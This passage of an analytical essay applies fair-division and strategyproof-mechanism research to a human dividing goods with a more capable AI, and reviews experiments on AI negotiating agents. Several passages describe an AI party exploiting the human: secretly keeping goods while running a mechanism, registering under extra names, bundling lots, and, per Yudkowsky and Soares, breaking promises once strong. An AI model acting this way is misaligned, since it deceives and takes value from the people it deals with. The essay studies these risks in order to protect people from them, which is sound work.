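Garg and colleagues designed a mechanism for long lists of goods. It converts each party's report into the bids that serve that party best, with the same total budget for everyone. In one illustration, one party bids 0.2 and 0.8 on two goods and the other bids 0.4 and 0.6. A dummy bidder then tops up the bids on each good to a total of 2. Each bidder gets a share of each good in proportion to its bid, and the two real parties split the dummy's share equally.

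| | First good | Second good |
|---|---|---|
| Party that bids 0.2 and 0.8 | 45% | 55% |
| Party that bids 0.4 and 0.6 | 55% | 45% |

A lottery then assigns whole goods while preserving each party's average value. The fractions give each party only a slight advantage, but over a long list of goods these advantages add up while good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so the final division is very likely to be envy-free. The proof requires that the parties disagree somewhat, on average, about how much each good is worth, and that no party's value comes mainly from a handful of goods.

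Halpern and colleagues' mechanisms are truthful in every case, not just on average, but their model requires the parties' tastes to be independent. Besides the mechanism that achieves 85.4% for two parties, they have a strategyproof one for any number of parties that achieves about 74.5% of the highest expected joint value. Another achieves 50% and is very likely to be envy-free when there are many goods. Garg and colleagues allow the parties' values to be correlated, which is more realistic if H and A both want goods that are useful for almost any purpose. Their mechanism gives A no reason to study H's preferences, but A would gain from knowing in advance how the lottery will turn out.

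## Mistakes people make when honesty is already the best strategy

A strategyproof mechanism protects H from a cleverer A only if H reports honestly. Honesty is H's best strategy under such a mechanism, but H may not realise this. The best evidence on how people behave when honesty is their best strategy comes from markets that match students to schools and doctors to hospitals.

### Sincere and sophisticated families

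*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) studies the rule that Boston used until 2005 to assign children to public schools. Each school first filled its places with children who had ranked it first, taking them in order of priority. It considered children who had ranked it second only if places were left, and so on down the list. A family that ranked a popular school first and didn't get in could find its second choice already full.

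In their model, sincere families always report their true ranking, while sophisticated families report the ranking that serves them best given what everyone else reports. Suppose three schools have one place each. One school, Ash, gives priority to Family 2, then 1, then 3. Another, Birch, gives priority to Family 3, then 2, then 1.

| | True ranking | Boston rule | Strategyproof rule |
|---|---|---|---|
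| Family 1 (sophisticated) | Birch, Ash, Cedar | Ash | Ash |
| Family 2 (sophisticated) | Birch, Cedar, Ash | Birch | Cedar |
| Family 3 (sincere) | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Cedar | Birch |

If everyone were honest under the Boston rule, Family 1 would end up at Cedar, its last choice. It does better by ranking Ash first, because it has priority over Family 3 there. Family 3, which ranked the schools honestly, then tries for Birch. It has the highest priority there, but Family 2 has already taken the place, so Family 3 gets its last choice.

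Boston switched to deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof for the students. Each child applies to their favourite school, which provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected children apply to their next choice and can displace someone with lower priority. No place is final until the rejections stop, so a family loses nothing by trying for its favourite first. In the example, every family now gets its second choice. Family 3 gains and Family 2 loses, although Family 2 could get Birch under the old rule by ranking the schools honestly.

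More generally, Pathak and Sönmez prove that the old rule works as if sincere families had lower priority than sophisticated ones at every school except their own first choice. Sophisticated families do at least as well in their best equilibrium as they would under deferred acceptance. When a sincere family becomes sophisticated, it is never worse off, and the families that were already sophisticated are never better off.

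This may explain why a group of about 180 well-informed Boston parents, who shared advice on how to rank schools, opposed the change. Meanwhile, nearly 20% of students had listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two, and 27% of them got no school on their list. According to Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, fairness to such families was a critical argument in Boston's decision.

A would have a similar reason to resist reform. Against an honest H, it can get about 80 points in Adjusted Winner but only 65 from the strategyproof one-good menu.

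Not every sincere family gained from the change in Boston, since the old rule also let some sincere families get ahead of others. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that when many students share the same priority, a large market contains many sincere and many strategic families who prefer the old rule, and many of each who prefer the new one.

### Misreports that cannot help

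The National Resident Matching Program assigns graduates of American medical schools to their first hospital jobs. Since 1998 it has used a form of deferred acceptance in which the applicants propose. Adjustments for couples keep it from being perfectly strategyproof, but simulations found that at most nine of the 20,000 or more applicants in a year could have gained by misreporting. The programme advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order of preference.

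Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed students at 23 medical schools in 2012, after they had submitted their rankings of jobs but before they knew the results. Of the 561 students in the analysis, 17% said their list did not match their true preferences. Only 5% said they had done this strategically. Many of the others mentioned family or location, so they may have ranked the jobs by what they wanted overall and taken "preferences" to mean something narrower.

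To check these answers, Rees-Jones also asked how happy and satisfied the students expected to be in each job. These expectations matched the rankings less closely among students who admitted misreporting, which suggests that they really had misreported. Strategic misreporting was more common among weaker students. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on an index of grades and test scores were 2 percentage points less likely to misreport strategically, a large difference given the overall rate of 5%.

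Other evidence points to higher rates. In *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, Li (2024) reports an experiment with the same algorithm and money at stake, in which 23% of medical students who had recently been through the match misreported. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, found that 63% of 140 students at one medical school expected their own competitiveness to influence their ranking at least moderately. Those students were in their third year and had not yet entered the match, so they may have behaved differently once they did.

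Researchers can rarely observe true preferences outside a laboratory, but they can infer some from the Israeli match for graduate study in psychology. Several institutions there offer places in the same programme with and without funding. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found applicants who ranked the unfunded place above the funded one. It is hard to see why anyone would prefer the same place with less money. This comparison misses every other kind of misreport, such as not ranking a favourite programme first because it seems unattainable.

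The organisers had even given applicants a lecture showing that the mechanism was strategyproof. Li reports that students in Hungary made the same mistake with scholarships worth thousands of euros. An applicant loses the money only if an honest ranking would have won it, so fewer applicants lost money than made the mistake.

Some economists think this behaviour partly reflects loss aversion. People may avoid ranking a long shot first because they don't want to get their hopes up, and as a result they may miss a place they could have had.

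H could make a similar mistake by using a trick that works in another procedure. For example, reporting a near-copy of A's values gains H points in Adjusted Winner but loses it points under the quadratic scoring rule or the one-good menu. The guarantee of half doesn't cover such mistakes. If H claimed to want only Z, the quadratic rule would leave it with 30 points.

### When honesty is obviously best

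Some strategyproof mechanisms are much easier to play than others. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a bidder's best bid is always their true value. But someone who values an item at $40 may be tempted to bid $50 to have a better chance of winning. To see the mistake, they have to work out that the higher bid changes the result only when the price is above $40. In an ascending auction, they only have to stay in until the price reaches $40.

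Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turns this difference into a definition. Take the first point at which honesty and some other strategy call for different actions. Honesty is obviously dominant if its worst possible result from there on is at least as good as the best possible result of the other strategy. In the earlier notation, with r now standing for anything the other side might still do or have done unseen, the condition is

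min over r of v(M(v, r)) ≥ max over r of v(M(v′, r)).

A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if, for every party, every true valuation and every alternative to honesty, the worst outcome from honesty is at least as good as the best outcome from the alternative, judged from the point where the two first diverge. This test is much harder to pass than the one for obvious manipulations, which compares worst cases with worst cases and best with best. Li proves that a strategy passes this test exactly when a person can recognise it as dominant without working out, case by case, how each action would turn out against each thing the others might do.

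To test the idea, Li had 144 people play in groups of four. In one game, players received cash prizes in order of priority, under two versions of the rules. In the sealed version, they submitted rankings, and a computer gave each player in turn their highest-ranked remaining prize. In the open version, they took turns picking a prize. The two versions should produce the same results, but 36% of the sealed games ended differently than they would have with honest play, compared with 7% of the open games.

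Higher stakes didn't help. In a single round with prizes of up to $15, the figures were 40% and 8%. A third of the players in the sealed version submitted a wrong ranking, and they lost $2.30 on average. They were ranking sums of money, so they can't have been unsure which prize was worth most.

The same test separates the mechanisms that H might use.

| H's decision | Worst result of honesty | Best result of a lie | Is honesty obviously best? |
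|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between Z and the pile with X and Y | 80 | 20 | Yes |
| Every good halved | 50 | 50 | Yes, as H decides nothing |
| Sealed report under the quadratic rule | 50 | 74 or more | No |
| Sealed choice from the one-good menu | 50 | 55 | No |
| One-good menu after A has openly named Z | 65 | 55 | Yes |

As the chooser in a single round of cut-and-choose, H always passes, because it can see exactly what each choice will bring. It needs no theory of what A wants or how A thinks. (The cutter has no such luck, as the self-defeating cuts in the laboratory showed.)

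A sealed report to the quadratic rule fails this test. An honest H gets only 50 if A's report matches H's, whereas the slightly false report of 45, 30 and 25 would get H 74 if A wanted only Z. Honesty would get H slightly more than 74 in that case, but H has to follow some algebra to see this, or take someone's word for it.

The last two rows suggest an easy improvement. If A chooses from the menu first and H can see the choice, H knows exactly what it will get by naming each good. A still has to choose without knowing what H will do, but a strong reasoner can cope with that. Honesty remains A's best choice as long as A expects H simply to take what H wants.

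An open procedure also requires less trust in whoever runs it. Li proves that a rule is obviously strategyproof exactly when the organiser can carry it out by making only promises that the affected participant could catch them breaking. In a sealed mechanism, H can't tell whether the mediator used A's report, or whether A saw H's report first. In the 2017 auction where American television stations sold broadcast rights, most bidders could not check the calculations, but each station only had to decide whether to accept the current offer or stay on the air. It could see that it should leave the auction once the offer fell below what the rights were worth to it.

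People sometimes have good reason to distrust an organiser's assurances. The residency programme once told medical students that honesty was their best strategy, even though its algorithm at the time did not make it so. Google made a similar claim about its advertising auctions. Li thinks both claims were genuine mistakes.

Li's definition leaves out other sources of difficulty. If White can force a win from some position in chess, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win. But even a grandmaster may be unable to find it. Similarly, a long procedure could pass Li's test and still confuse H, though a single choice between two piles could not.

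People may also recognize that honesty is the best strategy, even when it isn't obviously dominant, if they compare reports that differ only slightly. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) points out that the cases in which two neighbouring strategies lead to the same outcome can be ignored. For example, if a player in the sealed prize game swaps their top two prizes, the swap matters only if both are still available on their turn, and then they get the worse one. The shortcut is less useful under the quadratic rule, where almost any change to H's report alters the division.

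### Descriptions that show why honesty pays

A better explanation may help when the mechanism can't change. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, propose describing a mechanism to each participant in two steps. The other participants' reports determine a menu of items you could get, and you receive the one you ranked highest. Your report can't change the menu, so an honest ranking gets you the item you like most on it.

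Every strategyproof mechanism has a description of this kind, but it may be awkward. For deferred acceptance, the organiser runs a hypothetical match without you, in which the hospitals propose to the applicants. Your menu is every hospital that prefers you to the applicant it got in that match. Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no slight change to the usual step-by-step description of deferred acceptance can include such a menu. Their menu description also makes it harder to see that everyone's places will form a consistent match.

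The one-good menu is much easier to describe. H could receive these instructions: "We have split every good in half. From the first half, take all of any one good. A chooses from the second half, and you get what A leaves."

*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) tested several such descriptions on 542 people. Each person played ten rounds of deferred acceptance against three computerised participants and took a test on whether misreporting their preferences could ever get them a better result.

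| What participants learned | Average test score | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| How to calculate the result, traditional version | 56% | 56% |
| How to calculate the result, menu version | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook definition of strategyproofness in plain words | 62% | 53% |
| The two menu steps, without the calculation | 71% | 59% |

Three quarters of the people who learned the traditional description could work out a result correctly on their first attempt, but they scored hardly better on the test than people who had learned almost nothing. People can evidently know how a mechanism works without knowing that honesty is safe. The short menu description was best at teaching that honesty is safe, but even people who learned it ranked the prizes honestly only 59% of the time.

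That average combines two sharply different groups. People who scored above roughly 75–80% on the test mostly gave honest rankings 80–100% of the time, while those with lower scores did so about half the time, whether their scores were low or middling. Partial understanding therefore seems to help H little. It would be sensible to test H's understanding before the division and explain again if necessary.

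Telling people to report honestly may work better than explaining why they should. Rees-Jones cites an experiment with another strategyproof mechanism in which advice without an explanation produced far more honest reports than a detailed explanation did. But in another experiment, advice passed from one group of participants to the next made honesty less common over time. H needs advice from a source it has reason to trust, and A is a poor candidate because it is the other party.

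### Not knowing one's own values

William Vickrey, who analysed the second-price auction in 1961, recommended it partly because bidders could concentrate on working out what the item was worth to them. Working that out can be hard. *Natural interviewing equilibria in matching settings* notes that real participants may have only partial preferences. Medical students attend a median of 11 interviews before they rank jobs. Kyropoulou and colleagues cite an experiment in which several fair-division procedures, including Adjusted Winner, left people rather dissatisfied. The researchers blamed preferences that changed over time and goods whose value together differed from the sum of their separate values.

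Suppose H's true values are 50, 30 and 20, but H overestimates how much it will use X and sincerely believes its values are 70, 20 and 10. If A cuts and knows what H believes, A can offer H five sevenths of X and keep everything else. H thinks this pile is worth 50 and accepts it.

| Procedure | H's share as H sees it | H's share at its true values |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose, informed A cuts | 50 | 36 |
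| Quadratic rule, honest A | 60.5 | 53 |
| One-good menu, honest A | 80 | 65 |
| Every good halved | 50 | 50 |

Cut-and-choose guarantees H half the value only by H's own estimate. The two strategyproof menus do better here because A can't tailor its offer to H's mistake, and because H is right that X is its favourite. If H had wrongly believed that Z was its favourite, it would have lost 15 points under the one-good menu, the same as if it had lied, because a mediator who sees only the report can't tell a mistake from a lie.

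H can reduce the risk by trying out the goods before it reports, or by dividing a small part of the stock first. If it has no time for either, halving every good gives it half the total value, measured by its true values, even if it doesn't know those values.

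## Advantages that lie outside the reported values

A strategyproof mechanism only prevents A from gaining by reporting false values. A can still gain if it knows facts about the goods that H doesn't, draws up the list of goods, uses H's report in a later negotiation, runs the mechanism itself, or takes part under several names. It may also refuse to hand over H's share.

### Hidden facts about the goods

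Suppose H and A are dividing two lots of land, and both value each lot the same. The plain lot is worth 60. The other is worth 120 if there is ore under it and 20 if there isn't. The odds of ore are even, and only A has seen the survey.

H expects the uncertain lot to be worth 70. If there is no ore, A can put one lot in each pile, and H, choosing by expected value, takes the uncertain lot and gets 20 out of a total of 80. If there is ore, A puts slightly more than a fourteenth of the uncertain lot in the pile with the plain one. H then expects that pile to be worth just over 65, which is half the expected total, so it takes the pile and gets about 69 out of 180.

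H could try to work out why A has offered a particular cut. If A offers one lot against the other only when there is no ore, H should take the plain lot. But once A expects H to do this, it can make the same offer when there is ore and keep the lot worth 120. H can avoid guessing by tossing a coin to choose a pile, which gives H half of the true total on average, however A cuts.

As the cutter, H can guarantee itself half by halving each lot. This wastes nothing, because both sides want the same things. But H has to halve each lot, not just make two piles it values equally. If it puts the plain lot and a fourteenth of the other in one pile, the piles look equal to H, and A takes whichever is really better.

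| Procedure | H's value without ore (total 80) | H's value with ore (total 180) | H's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A makes its best cut, H goes by its estimate | 18.6 | 68.6 | 43.6 |
| H makes piles that only look equal, A chooses | 18.6 | 68.6 | 43.6 |
| A cuts, H tosses a coin | 40 on average | 90 on average | 65 |
| H halves each lot, A chooses | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| Quadratic rule, both honest | 36.7 | 88.5 | 62.6 |
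| One-good menu, both honest | 20 | 90 | 55 |

Hidden facts therefore change which role H should take. An honest H does better as the chooser when values are private, but when A knows facts that H doesn't, H is safest as the cutter, dividing every lot in half. If the lots can't be split, H should be the chooser and pick by coin toss, because as the cutter it would have to put different lots in each share, and A would leave it with the worse share.

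The last two rows show that H can lose under a strategyproof mechanism even when A reports honestly. The quadratic rule costs H little because it stays fairly close to halving. The one-good menu costs more, because H names the uncertain lot and A names the plain one when there is no ore. If A has to name its lot openly first, H can protect itself by naming the same one, which gives each side half of both lots. (When tastes really do differ, copying A in this way throws away the surplus.)

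### Buy-sell clauses between unequally informed partners

Buy-sell clauses, where one business partner names a price for a half share and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price, raise the same problem. Suppose A knows that the business is worth V to a single owner and names a price p. If H tosses a coin, A gets p when H buys and V − p when H sells. The average is V/2 whatever p is, so A can't gain by naming a false price.

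Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?*, prove that there is an equilibrium in which the informed partner names the true value and the other buys or sells at random. If the stakes are unequal, the uninformed partner has to buy with a probability equal to its own stake.

If H names the price instead, A can exploit any error in it. Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, calculate that naming the price costs an uninformed partner, on average, an eighth of the range of possible values if all of them are equally likely. In their example, the business would be worth between 600 and 1,200 under a single owner. A half share is worth 450 on average, but an uninformed partner who names the price expects only 375.

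An auction doesn't remove the informed partner's advantage. In *Partnership Dissolution and Proprietary Information*, Jianpei Li (2009) studies a sealed-bid auction in which the higher bidder gets the business and pays the other partner half of the winning bid. If the business is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, the uninformed partner's expected payoff is 16.7 in the auction, 25 if the informed partner names a buy-sell price, and 12.5 if the uninformed partner has to name it.

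Morgan (2004), in *Dissolving a partnership (un)fairly*, finds that divide-and-choose systematically favours the chooser when both partners have some private information about a common value. Binding arbitration can correct this. In Morgan's solution, as Landeo and Spier describe it, the arbitrator asks one partner to name a price and then tosses a coin to decide who buys.

In the laboratory experiment mentioned earlier, Landeo and Spier had 62 students play the two owners of a business that would be worth either 250 or 500 to a single owner. The table shows what the uninformed owner received.

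| | Uninformed owner names the price | Informed owner names the price |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of a business worth 250 | 113 | 137 |
| Average share of a business worth 500 | 139 | 258 |
| Equal splits of a business worth 500 | 7% | 40% |

The informed owners understated the price somewhat, naming 214 on average when a half share was worth 250. This was unprofitable because the uninformed owner could buy at the low price, and did so 90% of the time when the informed owner named 125.

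Contracts typically leave open who must name the price, which gives each partner a reason to wait for the other. In a later experiment with 36 people, neither partner made an offer in 24% of cases. The uninformed partner averaged 389, compared with 453 when the rules required the informed partner to name the price. Canadian courts normally order the partner best placed to value the business to go first.

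Li points out that the informed partner has little incentive to acquire the information if that rule gives it no more than half. If A had to pay for the ore survey, it might not do one, and both sides could then make worse use of the land.

### When the informed side can also do more with the goods

An advanced AI might both know more about a business and run it better, and these advantages call for opposite rules. Landeo and Spier recommend that the better-informed owner name the price when the owners differ only in knowledge, and that the less capable owner name it when they differ only in ability.

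Brooks and colleagues analyse a partner, A, who has both advantages. Suppose the business is worth between 400 and 1,000 to H, with all values equally likely, and is always worth 200 more to A. If A names the price, it picks one that makes H indifferent between buying and selling. H then gets half of its own value for the business, which averages 350. If H names the price, its best choice is 350, which gives it about 308 on average. H does poorly in either role, since half of the value to A would average 450. By the same calculation, H should name the price only if A's greater ability adds more than 300, which is half the width of the range.

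Economists call values interdependent when what one side knows affects what the goods are worth to the other. In an example from de Frutos and Kittsteiner (2006), *Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Buy-Sell Clauses*, the business is worth v to the informed partner and v/3 + 33.3 to the other, where v is between 0 and 100.

| Way of assigning the business | Expected joint value |
|---|---|
| Always to the partner who values it more | 58.3 |
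| Buy-sell clause, informed partner names the price | 58.0 |
| Auction | 52.6 |
| Coin toss | 50.0 |

The informed partner conceals some of what it knows by stating a value for the whole business of 40 whenever v is below 40, and of 60 whenever v is above 60. The uninformed partner buys at 40, sells at 60 and tosses a coin in between. The clause comes within 0.3 points of full efficiency, and no other mechanism that both partners would accept does better in this example. But the uninformed partner expects only 25, no more than from a coin toss, so the informed partner gets the entire gain of 8 points. The auction would leave the uninformed partner with 19.4.

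The partners could do better by postponing part of the payment. De Frutos and Kittsteiner cite a two-stage mechanism by Claudio Mezzetti that assigns the business first and settles the payments once the new owner has seen what the business is worth. H could similarly accept a share of the proceeds from the ore, if it could check the accounts.

### Who draws up the list

Suppose A draws up the list for the one-good menu in the running example and offers Y and Z only as a package, perhaps because Y is the road to Z. X and the package are each worth 50 points to H. A breaks the tie by moving a hundredth of Y into the lot with X, so H names that lot. A names the package and gets about 80 points to H's 50, even though both have reported honestly.

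| Lots on the list | One-good menu (H, A) | Adjusted Winner, both honest | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z separately | 65, 65 | 65 each | 54.5 each |
| X; Y with Z | 50, 80 | 61.5 each | 54.5 each |
| X with Y; Z | 80, 50 | 61.5 each | 54.5 each |
| X with Z; Y | 50, 50 | 50 each | 50 each |

Bundling can therefore give A everything it could have gained by lying in Adjusted Winner. The quadratic rule protects H better, because honest parties always gain equally from it. A can shrink that gain by bundling, but it can't take H's share. Splitting a good can also change the outcome. If the list showed X as two half-sized lots, H would name Y under the one-good menu and get 55 points, while A would get 60.

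A could also leave a good off the list. If A treats Z as its own property from the start, H is guaranteed only half the value of X and Y, which is 40 points. H can reduce these risks by agreeing on the list before either side learns the other's tastes, or by using a rule that leaves the list-maker little to gain.

A may also gain from the choice of procedure. Brooks and colleagues show that partners rarely want to use an optional buy-sell clause, because an ordinary take-it-or-leave-it offer usually lets the proposer keep more. In a survey of American real-estate companies, all 33 respondents had such clauses, but 82% rarely or never used them.

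The brewer Carlsberg had a clause of this kind with Scottish & Newcastle, its partner in a Russian joint venture. When Carlsberg wanted full control of the venture, it joined Heineken in a bid for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle. A Scottish & Newcastle executive said that Carlsberg hoped to get the venture "on the cheap". Scottish & Newcastle took legal action but accepted the takeover in 2008. H should therefore make sure that any procedure protecting it is compulsory.

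### What an honest report gives away

Strategyproofness applies to each division on its own. Suppose H and A use the quadratic rule today, and A will cut a similar stock of goods tomorrow. H gets 54.5 points today by reporting honestly. Even if the mediator keeps H's report secret, A can work out H's exact values from the division, its own report and the formula. A can then use those values to cut tomorrow's goods so that H gets only 50 points.

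H could instead claim to value all three goods equally, which would lose it only 1.2 points today. If A believes the report, tomorrow it will offer H all of X and half of Y, which are really worth 65 points to H. H would gain 15 points from this, so honesty is no longer its best strategy over the two days.

H and A can avoid this problem by committing to a strategyproof mechanism for both divisions. Otherwise, H may prefer a mechanism that requires less information, such as the one-good menu, which reveals only which good H likes best.

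### Who runs the mechanism, and under how many names

In a sealed second-price auction with bids of $100 and $60, the auctioneer can tell the winner that the second bid was $99 without anyone noticing. The economists Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call a mechanism credible if the operator can't gain from a deviation that no participant could detect. They show that a revenue-maximising auction can't be sealed, strategyproof and credible all at once, though an ascending auction can be both strategyproof and credible.

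H still has some protection if A itself runs the quadratic rule. H knows its own report and can see the whole division, so it can check whether some report by A would have produced that division. Any deviation that passes this check has the same effect as a misreport by A, which can't benefit A under a strategyproof rule.

This argument fails when H can't see everything. Under Partial Allocation, the operator is supposed to discard 35% of each good. If A secretly kept the discarded goods, it would have about 77 points instead of 42.

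Most of the guarantees also depend on the number of parties. If A registers as two parties under different names, an equal split of every good gives H 33.3 points and A 66.7. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because honest reporting is still a dominant strategy for each name. Economists call a mechanism false-name-proof if nobody can gain by posing as several parties.

A party can also capture the surplus by taking part under extra names. When H and A are the only parties, the division that maximises the product of the reported values gives them 65 points each. If A takes part under two names and reports its true values under both, H gets X, worth 50, and A gets Y and Z, worth 80. If A instead reports values close to H's under both names, an envy-free division may leave H with little more than two thirds of X, or about 33 points, and A with about 87.

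H can prevent this by fixing each side's share regardless of how many participants it sends. But copies of an AI system might be separate parties with their own claims, so the two sides would have to agree on who counts as a party before dividing anything.

### Whether anyone enforces the result

Every guarantee so far assumes that the parties receive their shares. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would not keep a bargain it made with people while it was still weak.

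They argue that people evolved an instinct to keep promises because a good reputation was useful among those they dealt with repeatedly, and that training an AI is unlikely to reproduce this instinct. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep a promise, since nobody could punish it for breaking one. Even if a young AI could bind its future self, people couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake, so an AI that kept its word only with those who could tell would have no reason to keep it with people.

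Yudkowsky and Soares allow an exception. Researchers at their institute, MIRI, wrote programs that could read each other's code. One, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and any two versions of FairBot do cooperate. People could make a similar bargain if they understood an AI well enough to predict how it would decide once it was superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares think people are far from being able to do this.

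One reply is that the argument applies best to a single huge bargain in which people hand over power first and the AI does its part later. Salib and Goldstein propose giving human-level AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. Each exchange could then be small, and a party that cheated would lose the benefits of future trade. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, so the two positions differ mainly over how long such an arrangement could last.

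Another reply is that even a slight preference for keeping its word would lead a very powerful AI to hand over H's share, because it would give up so little by doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any such preference would probably take a strange form that something other than flourishing people would satisfy better.

If the argument is right, no division procedure can protect H from an A that has become strong enough to take everything. Until then, H can rely less on promises by insisting that both sides receive their shares at the same time. If A offers H 65 points later instead of 50 now, H should accept only if it thinks the chance that A will deliver them is above 77%.

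## AI agents as opponents and as advocates

So far we have assumed that A can work out what H wants and use that knowledge to get a larger share. Researchers have tested both abilities in language models, mostly by having the models negotiate. A negotiation has no fixed procedure, so neither side is guaranteed half. None of the negotiation experiments used cut-and-choose, Adjusted Winner or a strategyproof mechanism, so they provide evidence about A's abilities but only indirect evidence about how those procedures would turn out.

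### Working out what the other side wants

In Deal or No Deal, an early test from 2017, two players divide a few books, hats and balls that they value differently. A later test, CaSiNo, is closer to the running example. Two campers chat about how to share nine packages, three each of food, water and firewood. Each camper privately ranks the three goods, and a package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points to them depending on its rank.

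In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) tried to recover a camper's ranking from conversations between people.

| Method | Whole ranking right | Favourite right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 17% | 33% |
| Language model with 70 billion parameters, instructions only | 37% | 63% |
| Best earlier specialised model | 49% | 70% |
| Language model with 8 billion parameters, trained for the task | 54% | 76% |

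The larger model was also overconfident, and its probabilities for the six possible rankings were less accurate than equal probabilities would have been. Both models are small by current standards, so these figures probably understate what the strongest systems can do.

In CaSiNo, the ranking fixes the values exactly. In the running example it doesn't, but it still helps a cutter. A can offer H a choice between X with half of Y and Z with the other half, which gives A and H 65 points each. To make this cut, A only has to know that H prefers X to Z. If A were right about H's favourite 76% of the time, it could expect at least 0.76 × 65 + 0.24 × 35, or about 58 points, compared with 50 for an honest cut.

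H has no reason to object to this, since it also gets half of the surplus. To hold H to 50, A has to know how much more H wants X than the other goods. By the earlier estimate, A could still expect 73 with an error of 3 points, but only 64 with an error of 10, which is no better than if it knew only H's ranking.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger problem, in which two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale. In some negotiations, an agent received a rough ranking of the other side's priorities. Halfway through, informed buyers' agents were right in more than 70% of what they had written about the seller's main priorities. Agents without the ranking also did better than chance, so they must have learned something from the conversation. But neither experiment tested whether a model could estimate values like 50, 30 and 20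 to within a few points.

H might also mislead a model that uses what H says. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a method that estimates negotiators' preferences from both what they say and what they offer. The paper reports better results than using offers alone or a language model's direct guess, but the method assumes that people mean what they say.

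### Using that knowledge

Agents selling and buying cars gained surprisingly little from knowing the other side's priorities. The scores below run from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best possible deal for that side).

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 |
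| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

Cosentino and colleagues found that when only the seller's agent knew what the buyer wanted, the seller did worse and the buyer did better. Sellers' agents tended to offer buyers what they wanted without getting enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring the agents to write down what they would give and what they would ask for in return didn't help.

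Cui and Lin similarly found that their small model made the best choice under its own beliefs, correct or not, only 42% of the time. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that models also ignored their bargaining position, and that sellers still opened at extremely high prices when their position was weak.

I would not rely on these failures to protect H, because they arise in open-ended haggling. In cut-and-choose, A only has to apply the ratio rule. It could use a language model to estimate H's values and an ordinary program to choose the cut. Such programs can already trade well. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents built on Bayesian statistics achieved 74–80% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 54–69% for people and GPT-4o.

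### Stronger agents against weaker ones

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then bargained without consulting anyone. The experimenters ran the market four times. In two runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

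For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same person for $38.

People showed little sign of noticing, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed runs, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment can't show that Opus won by understanding the other side better. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, whereas Haiku asked $40 and got $35.

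In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over the prices of vehicles, electronics and real estate. Only the seller's agent had access to the item's cost to the seller, and only the buyer's agent had access to the buyer's budget. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1–2% more, and sellers with a weaker agent received 7–14% less, than when DeepSeek-R1 negotiated for both sides. The sellers' profits would fall by a larger percentage, since they had costs to cover. No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether people with weaker agents would have noticed their losses.

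Some of the losses came from simple mistakes. Buyers' agents often revealed their budgets when asked, despite instructions not to, and sellers' agents then sometimes charged more than the list price. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its buyer's budget in 12% of cases.

A more capable model doesn't always get a larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Replacing a buyer's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share of the surplus only from 37.9% to 35.2%. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept just 27% when it sold to other companies' models. Ability mattered more for avoiding loss-making contracts, which the weakest group of models accepted in 19% of negotiations and the strongest group never accepted.

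Against people, GPT-5's results varied with the task. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) matched it with business students who had just taken a negotiation course. When they bargained only over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60% of the gains. When they bargained over several terms of a job, which is more like dividing X, Y and Z, it took 46%, not significantly different from the students' 54%. However, the students had received extra coaching just before the job task.

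### Language models as dividers

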